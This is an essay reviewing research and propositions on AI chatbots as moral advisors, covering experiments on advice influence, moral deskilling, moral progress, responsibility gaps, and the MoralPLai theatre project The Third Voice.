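Action enhancement means that the user carries out an ethical decision. According to the first part of Proposition 8, either type of system can lead to this but does not guarantee it. A person with malicious aims can reason well, and a participatory system may only confirm the user's existing beliefs. Poszler and Lange also expect people to ignore a heteronomous system that contradicts their intuitions.

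That last point looks too pessimistic, at least for unfamiliar dilemmas. In one of the four studies in Wolff's *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), people made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. They stuck to their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's arguments against their own judgments in two dilemmas, and more than 30% reversed their judgment in each. But few people have settled views on trolley problems, and their views on abortion or eating meat may be much harder to change.

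The effect may also depend on which choice the advice favors. In another of Wolff's studies, which used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, deontological advice reliably increased deontological choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiments, in which most people approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it. Participants in all of these studies only responded to imagined cases, so the results don't show how people act on a moral decision, which is the subject of Proposition 8.

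The second part of the proposition is a claim in moral philosophy. Poszler and Lange call it questionable whether a decision made with an outcome-oriented system is "ethical" at all, because such systems limit autonomy. They draw on Kant's distinction between acting merely in accordance with duty and acting from duty. If the shopper who received ten euros too much returns the money only because a phone app said to, the act has no moral worth for Kant, because the shopper does what duty requires but not because they recognize that the money belongs to someone else.

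A person who judges acts by their results would disagree, because the cashier gets the ten euros back either way. Liu and colleagues are otherwise critical of artificial moral advisors, but concede that such advisors are least controversial from a utilitarian perspective. A utilitarian might still object to deference if the advice is often wrong or if people can't cope without it, but both objections are about consequences and require evidence.

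Even someone who cares about motives need not fully share the doubt. A shopper who isn't sure what honesty requires, and asks because they badly want to do the right thing, seems to be acting from duty, even though the knowledge comes from another source. The shopper does lack understanding, which is closer to the usual complaint against moral deference. Landes and colleagues illustrate that complaint with someone who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend or a priest says so.

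The two parts of Proposition 8 are also hard to reconcile. If a decision made out of deference can't be ethical, a system that people simply obey can't produce ethical action, however good the results. Researchers testing the proposition would have to record separately whether people did the right thing and why they did it.

### Trust and influence

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Of those who saw no advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Others saw Appiah's advice next to GPT-4's and said which was more useful. Appiah's was preferred by 53.2% when the advice was labelled and 46.3% when it was not. The drop from 72.6% may partly reflect the change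 of question. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated AI advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. Such ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, and advice that reads well is not always good.

Landes and colleagues report that Myers and Everett (2025) found people consider human advisors more trustworthy than AI even when the advice is identical. But trust is a poor predictor of how much advice influences people. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice swayed them equally under either label.

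In their second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions and got either useful or useless answers. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless chatbot suggested holding daily interpretive dance sessions and buying at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated the useless chatbot far lower, but its ordinary advice on a moral dilemma then influenced them about as much as the useful chatbot's did.

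Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors in any of the four studies. In one, participants saw advice from both at once, and when the two disagreed, they relied on the content and how helpful it seemed. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though not on every decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but trust in AI made no difference. Tamura and colleagues also found that general trust in AI didn't predict who reversed their judgment.

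Telling users that advice comes from an AI, or even giving them reason to distrust it, may therefore protect them less than one would hope. These experiments compare different sources or directions of advice. They show that advice influences people, but they do not test whether a system that asks questions would serve them better than one that recommends an answer.

### Questions against recommendations

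The obvious test of Propositions 3 and 6 is to give some people a chatbot that asks them questions and others one that recommends an answer. No such trial on moral decisions seems to have been published yet. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an experiment on personal decisions with two assistants that both ask questions. One keeps a profile of how the user has been thinking and uses it to decide whether to broaden the reflection or ask for more depth. The other bases its next question only on the conversation. Neither gives directive advice, so the experiment can help designers improve an assistant's questions but can't show whether asking questions is better than recommending an answer.

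*Staying with the Uncertainty* comes closer in design, but its users are simulated by language models. It compares six styles of moral advisor. Three are meant to preserve the user's uncertainty, by adding perspectives, leaving a tension unresolved or reflecting on how the user is thinking. The other three are ordinary, persuasive and sycophantic. The three uncertainty styles differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how far the simulated users revised their positions. If people respond the same way, a trial that only counts changes of mind could miss the effect that Proposition 3 predicts.

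However, simulated users are a doubtful substitute for people. Some models reproduced human ambiguity by having different simulated people disagree, and others by having each one hedge. No model was best overall. A simulated user also has no reason to leave an unpleasant conversation early.

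## Long-term effects on society, and Poszler's advice to developers and users

The experiments on moral advice followed people for at most about two weeks after they had talked to a chatbot. Poszler and Lange's remaining three propositions concern changes that could take years and affect a whole society. People may lose skill at making moral decisions, moral progress may slow, and it may become unclear who is responsible for a decision. In all three cases, Poszler and Lange expect outcome-oriented systems, which steer the user toward an answer, to do more harm than process-oriented ones, which guide the user's own reasoning.

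### Moral deskilling

According to Proposition 4, systems contribute more to moral deskilling, the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, as they move from process-oriented to outcome-oriented navigation. The argument comes from virtue ethics, which starts from good character rather than rules or results. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2013 that people acquire virtues by exercising them, so a person becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth. With enough practice, people develop practical wisdom, the ability to see quickly what a new situation demands. Someone who only approves or vetoes a machine's suggestions practises a small part of this skill, and may eventually be unable to make a sound judgment alone. Eisikovits and Feldman, whom Poszler and Lange also cite, suggest that the loss could spread from people's work to their private lives.

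Suppose a hospital's software always recommends which patient should get the last intensive-care bed. After five years, a junior doctor may have confirmed hundreds of recommendations without ever having to explain to a colleague why one patient should come first. A senior doctor who made such decisions for 20 years before the software arrived may lose the skill slowly or hardly at all. "Deskilling" covers both cases, but the junior doctor never acquired the skill. A hospital could help trainees acquire it by having them decide some cases before they see the recommendation.

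In a later lecture, which IEAI summarises in *Guest Lecture at TH Ingolstadt on AI Chatbots as Moral Dialog Partners*, Poszler distinguished four roles that AI can play in influencing moral behaviour: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. A delegate presumably decides on the person's behalf, so this role would give the person the least practice in making ethical decisions.

Lara answers Vallor's worry by arguing that a Socratic assistant gives its users practice, so over time they should learn to decide without it. This is plausible, but someone could become good at answering the assistant's questions without learning to ask them. Researchers could test this by taking the assistant away and seeing whether people raise the same questions themselves. Practice also works best when people learn how well they did. The doctor will find out whether the patient survived, but nothing that happens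 afterwards will show whether the choice was fair.

Biggar, writing about military AI, expects some virtues to weaken while others grow. Soldiers who fight from a distance may lose physical courage because they seldom need it, but they could become more prudent. This is a fair warning against counting only the losses, but courage mostly helps people carry out a decision, while Vallor is concerned with the ability to reach a good one. Prudence is part of that ability, but operators will only become more prudent if they still have real judgments to make. Operators with only a few seconds to veto a target will probably lose courage without becoming more prudent.

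Very few studies have measured these effects. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers on how digital technology harms thinking, but only 21 of them are about AI. Those 21 studied almost exclusively adults and university students and relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Self-reports are a poor way to detect deskilling, because people who no longer notice moral issues won't report missing them. The review is about cognition, such as attention, memory and critical thinking, so it offers at most indirect evidence about moral skill.

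Žnidarič and colleagues looked only for harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so their review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. They call it a hypothesis that AI erodes higher-order thinking. They also cite reviews that found that earlier fears of "digital dementia" were vastly overstated, which is a reason not to assume the worst about AI. Their search ended in August 2025.

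Some direct evidence of deskilling comes from tasks that are not moral. Buçinca and colleagues cite the case of accountants whose loss of skill became apparent when a system they had used for years to manage fixed assets was discontinued. In their own experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better explanation could prevent this kind of loss. The 628 participants had to choose which exercise to recommend.

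Some participants saw an AI recommendation with an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of the recommendation. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which compared the recommendation with the answer a person would probably have given. For example, if the AI recommended swimming and predicted that most people would say running, it might explain only why swimming is better than running in this case. Participants who saw contrastive explanations improved their unaided skill significantly more than the others, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

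This result complicates Proposition 4, because both groups received a recommendation. Both versions look outcome-oriented by the review's definitions, yet one built more skill. How a system explains its answer may therefore matter as much as whether it gives one. However, Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, on a task where a computer model could supply the better answer. A version for moral decisions would have to predict users' mistakes, so its designers would need a view about what is right.

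### Moral progress

Poszler and Lange follow Frank in defining moral progress as the discovery and application of new values, or a new sensitivity to sources of harm. According to Proposition 9, systems contribute less to moral progress as they move toward outcome-oriented navigation. This argument depends on the assumption that progress needs dissent. If everyone agrees on a moral question, nobody has a reason to look at it again, and shared mistakes go unnoticed.

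For example, under English law in 1850, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband. An advisor that followed the law and respectable opinion of the time would have told a husband that he was entitled to the money. Parliament changed the law in 1870, after years of campaigning by people who thought respectable opinion was wrong. If most husbands, wives and members of Parliament had consulted the same advisor, the campaigners might have found it harder to persuade them.

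Scholars in the review describe several ways this could happen. Users may stop thinking of options the system doesn't offer. Designers may favour considerations they can turn into numbers, such as the chance of survival, over ones they can't, such as a promise to a patient. French and Lindsay add that the longer people use an autonomous system, the less confident they may feel about challenging it. Deskilling would make this worse, because it takes moral skill to see that an accepted practice is wrong.

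The argument is strongest for a widely used heteronomous system, whose programmers choose the principles. It is weaker for participatory systems, where users choose them, because a thousand users with different principles would get different advice. Each might become more set in their views while society kept its disagreements. A system with fixed principles can also be ahead of its time. An advisor in 1850 that counted everyone's interests equally would probably have objected to the law on wages. Since Frank's definition includes applying new values as well as discovering them, an outcome-oriented system could contribute to progress by showing people what their stated principles require.

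A process-oriented system isn't necessarily safe either. If hundreds of millions of people discuss their moral problems with the same chatbot, and it tends to raise the same considerations, their views could become more alike even if it never recommends a decision. The number of people who share a system may matter more for moral progress than its type. Researchers would also struggle to test Proposition 9 as it stands, because they would first have to agree on which changes count as progress. They could more easily measure whether regular users of one chatbot come to hold more similar views, and whether those users can still state the case against their own views.

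### Moral responsibility

A moral responsibility gap arises when nobody can properly be held morally responsible for an outcome. According to Proposition 7, systems contribute more to such gaps as they move from process-oriented to outcome-oriented navigation. Poszler and Lange assume that a person can be responsible only if they have control over the outcome and know the alternatives and what each is likely to lead to.

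A doctor who uses software to allocate the intensive-care bed may fail to meet both conditions. The doctor lacks control if the hospital forbids overriding the software or allows only a few seconds to do so. The doctor can also lose control less visibly, if the software has led them to act on values they never meant to adopt. The doctor lacks knowledge if the software does not show why it favours one patient, or if it hides the other options. The programmers knew nothing about these two patients, and punishing the software would make little sense. Poszler and Lange conclude that the gap widens as the user becomes more passive.

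This shows that the doctor's responsibility can shrink, but not that nobody is responsible. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but is still to blame for driving drunk. Similarly, managers who buy an opaque system and forbid staff to override it have made a choice with foreseeable results. Programmers who build in a principle such as "sickest first" also know in general what it will do, even if they never meet the patients.

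Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that responsibility remains with people, because an algorithm is not autonomous or conscious. The difficulty is how to divide it. Their running example is software that plans delivery routes. If its designers minimise distance, they may remove the slack that gave drivers time to rest. The manager who uses the software knows from experience about exceptions that the designers couldn't foresee. The designers and the manager may each assume that a problem is the other's concern, so nobody deals with it. They therefore see many apparent gaps in responsibility as failures to agree in advance on who should look after what, which organisations can fix.

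In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six actions selectable or greyed out those it rated most unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

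People who had only one action to select felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference to how responsible people felt. The single-action group made better decisions, but cutting the number of actions from six to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy. People could always refuse to act, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

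It is less clear whether the single-action group shifted the blame to the AI. According to the paper's abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but according to the results section, they differed significantly between the group with one action and the group with six. Judgments of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

For Proposition 7, the result suggests a threshold more than a gradual decline, since people felt responsible as long as they had some choice. But feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and in the last round nobody could have prevented the crash, however many actions they could select. People with more actions may also have been thinking of their own mistakes in earlier rounds, which the single-action group had less opportunity to make. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the feeling of responsibility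 by offering "pseudo-choices", options that can't change the outcome. An overseer given such options might accept the blame for something they couldn't control.

### Advice to developers

Poszler and Lange advise companies to build process-oriented systems where possible and to avoid outcome-oriented ones, especially the heteronomous kind. They would give the same advice even if those systems' recommendations led to better decisions, because they expect the systems to damage people's free will and ability to make moral decisions.

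This advice gives much more weight to the person deciding than to others affected by the decision. A patient who needs the bed has good reason to prefer the system that leads to the fairest allocation, even if the doctor learns less from it. The advice is therefore most convincing for private matters, where there is time to think and the user bears most of the consequences. In an emergency, a patient could die while the doctor works through a series of probing questions. A hospital might do better with a system that gives a clear recommendation in emergencies, and regular practice in discussing difficult cases at other times.

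If a company still builds an outcome-oriented system, Poszler and Lange recommend two countermeasures from other scholars. The company should disclose the moral stance behind each recommendation so that users can compare it with their own. It should also tell users that they must assess the output themselves and remain accountable for what they do with it.

Disclosure makes sense when the designers have chosen a principle. A doctor who learns that the software puts the sickest patient first can see why it favours the older patient and may have grounds to disagree. Disclosure is much harder for a general chatbot, whose advice may follow no single principle. The company could describe how it trained and instructed the model, but a user still would not know which values produced a particular answer.

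A more basic problem is that the notice about accountability can't give users control. If a drone overseer can select only one action, a banner reading "you remain responsible" won't help them prevent a crash, and may just make it easier for the company to blame them afterwards. For the notice to be fair, users need enough time to decide, the relevant facts, a real alternative and the authority to refuse the recommendation without being penalised. A company that provides all this has already dealt with most of the responsibility gap.

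A notice could still be useful to people who have control but might forget to use it. It probably wouldn't help them much, though, since in the experiments on moral advice, giving people reasons to distrust a chatbot did little to reduce its influence. Asking users for their own judgment before they see the recommendation would probably help more, although Buçinca and colleagues note that people tend to dislike getting AI support after they have decided.

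It is unclear whether companies will follow such advice. Lange said at a 2026 forum that companies increasingly consult ethicists but often give them no power to decide (IEAI, *TRAIF 2026 Panel on AI Communication*, 2026). Lange also described companies that had stopped developing a product after a structured ethical discussion, and argued that decision-makers need to take part in such discussions.

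### MoralPLai and *The Third Voice*

Poszler's MoralPLai project studies the chatbots people already use rather than specialised decision-support systems. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the project interviewed experts about chatbots as moral dialogue partners. According to IEAI's *SPT 2025 in Eindhoven* (2025), Poszler drew on interviews with 13 experts in ethics, psychology and computer science. The experts saw advantages in chatbots' constant availability and anonymity, particularly for matters people are ashamed to discuss, and in their ability to offer diverse perspectives. Their concerns included moral deskilling, the diffusion of responsibility, invented facts and echo chambers, in which a chatbot reinforces what the user already thinks. They recommended moderating content, prompting chatbots for several perspectives, and checking advice against other sources.

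Some of these findings soon became outdated. In an interview published by IEAI, Poszler recalled that experts interviewed early on had described certain models as giving rather one-sided advice, with no alternative viewpoints. Later versions offered more diverse perspectives in response to the same prompts. This observation is informal, and Poszler doesn't name the models, but it bears on Proposition 9 because it suggests that a chatbot's moral advice can change. But the companies that update the models decide how it changes, and users may not notice. Poszler has therefore called for a standardised test to track chatbots' responses over time.

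The project turned the expert interviews into a play, *The Third Voice*, which premiered at the Amerikahaus in Munich on 22 May 2025. A doctor is on trial for relying on a chatbot called AITHONA to advise a terminally ill patient who is considering whether to stop treatment. The doctor insists that the chatbot only provided information and that the decision remained the doctor's own. The doctor's lonely teenage daughter turns to the same chatbot for emotional support. The script includes verbatim excerpts from the interviews, and ChatGPT generated AITHONA's closing lines. The play ends without a verdict, and IEAI (2025) reports that the audience then acted as the judge in a poll on who was responsible.

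This is an example of the problem in Proposition 7. Under Poszler and Lange's two conditions, the answer would depend on whether the doctor had time to question the advice and could tell where it came from. A doctor who met both conditions and still passed the advice on unchecked would have little excuse.

Poszler also studied the audience. In an abstract for the computing ethics conference ETHICOMP (*Program for Wednesday, September 17th*, 2025), she observes that such arts projects often neglect to evaluate what their audiences learn. More than 250 people attended the event. IEAI's *From stage to society* (2026) lists 141 responses to a poll right after the play, 44 to a survey a few weeks later and 21 interviews some months after that. The team also collected sticky notes in the foyer and held its own debriefing.

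People described the play as intense and timely, and many found the characters relatable. Their takeaways for their own use of chatbots were practical:

- Ask the chatbot to pose questions instead of giving answers.
- Ask it for several perspectives.
- Seek human guidance as well, or use it instead.
- Check the information and think critically about the response.

Users could turn a general chatbot into something like Lara's Socratic assistant by asking it to pose questions, at no cost and without waiting for a developer to redesign it. But they would have to remember to do this when they are worried and would much rather have an answer. The published findings don't show whether anyone in the audience later did so.

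The results also come from people who chose to attend a play about AI ethics, and fewer than one in five of them answered the later survey. According to IEAI's *ETHICOMP 2025 in Lisbon* (2025), around a third of the audience worked in academia and most held at least a master's degree. Most survey participants thought theatre was an effective way to raise awareness and said the play had deepened their understanding. But some neither agreed nor disagreed that they had left with more information than they came with, which Poszler plausibly attributes to how much they already knew. All these answers are self-reports. A short knowledge test before and after the play, or a comparison with people who had only read a summary of the research, would have given better evidence of learning.

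Poszler planned to publish three articles in 2026, on the expert interviews, the script and the audience study. Neither the interview study nor the audience study seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and after the 2026 forum IEAI still described the script as coming soon. IEAI says on its project page, *MoralPLai* (2025), that the interview findings were published in academic journals, but the only written output it lists there is a research brief. IEAI announced the brief in *Research Brief on Conversations With and About AI Chatbots* (2025). The brief draws on contributions that the team invited from experts in March and April 2025, after the interviews had ended.
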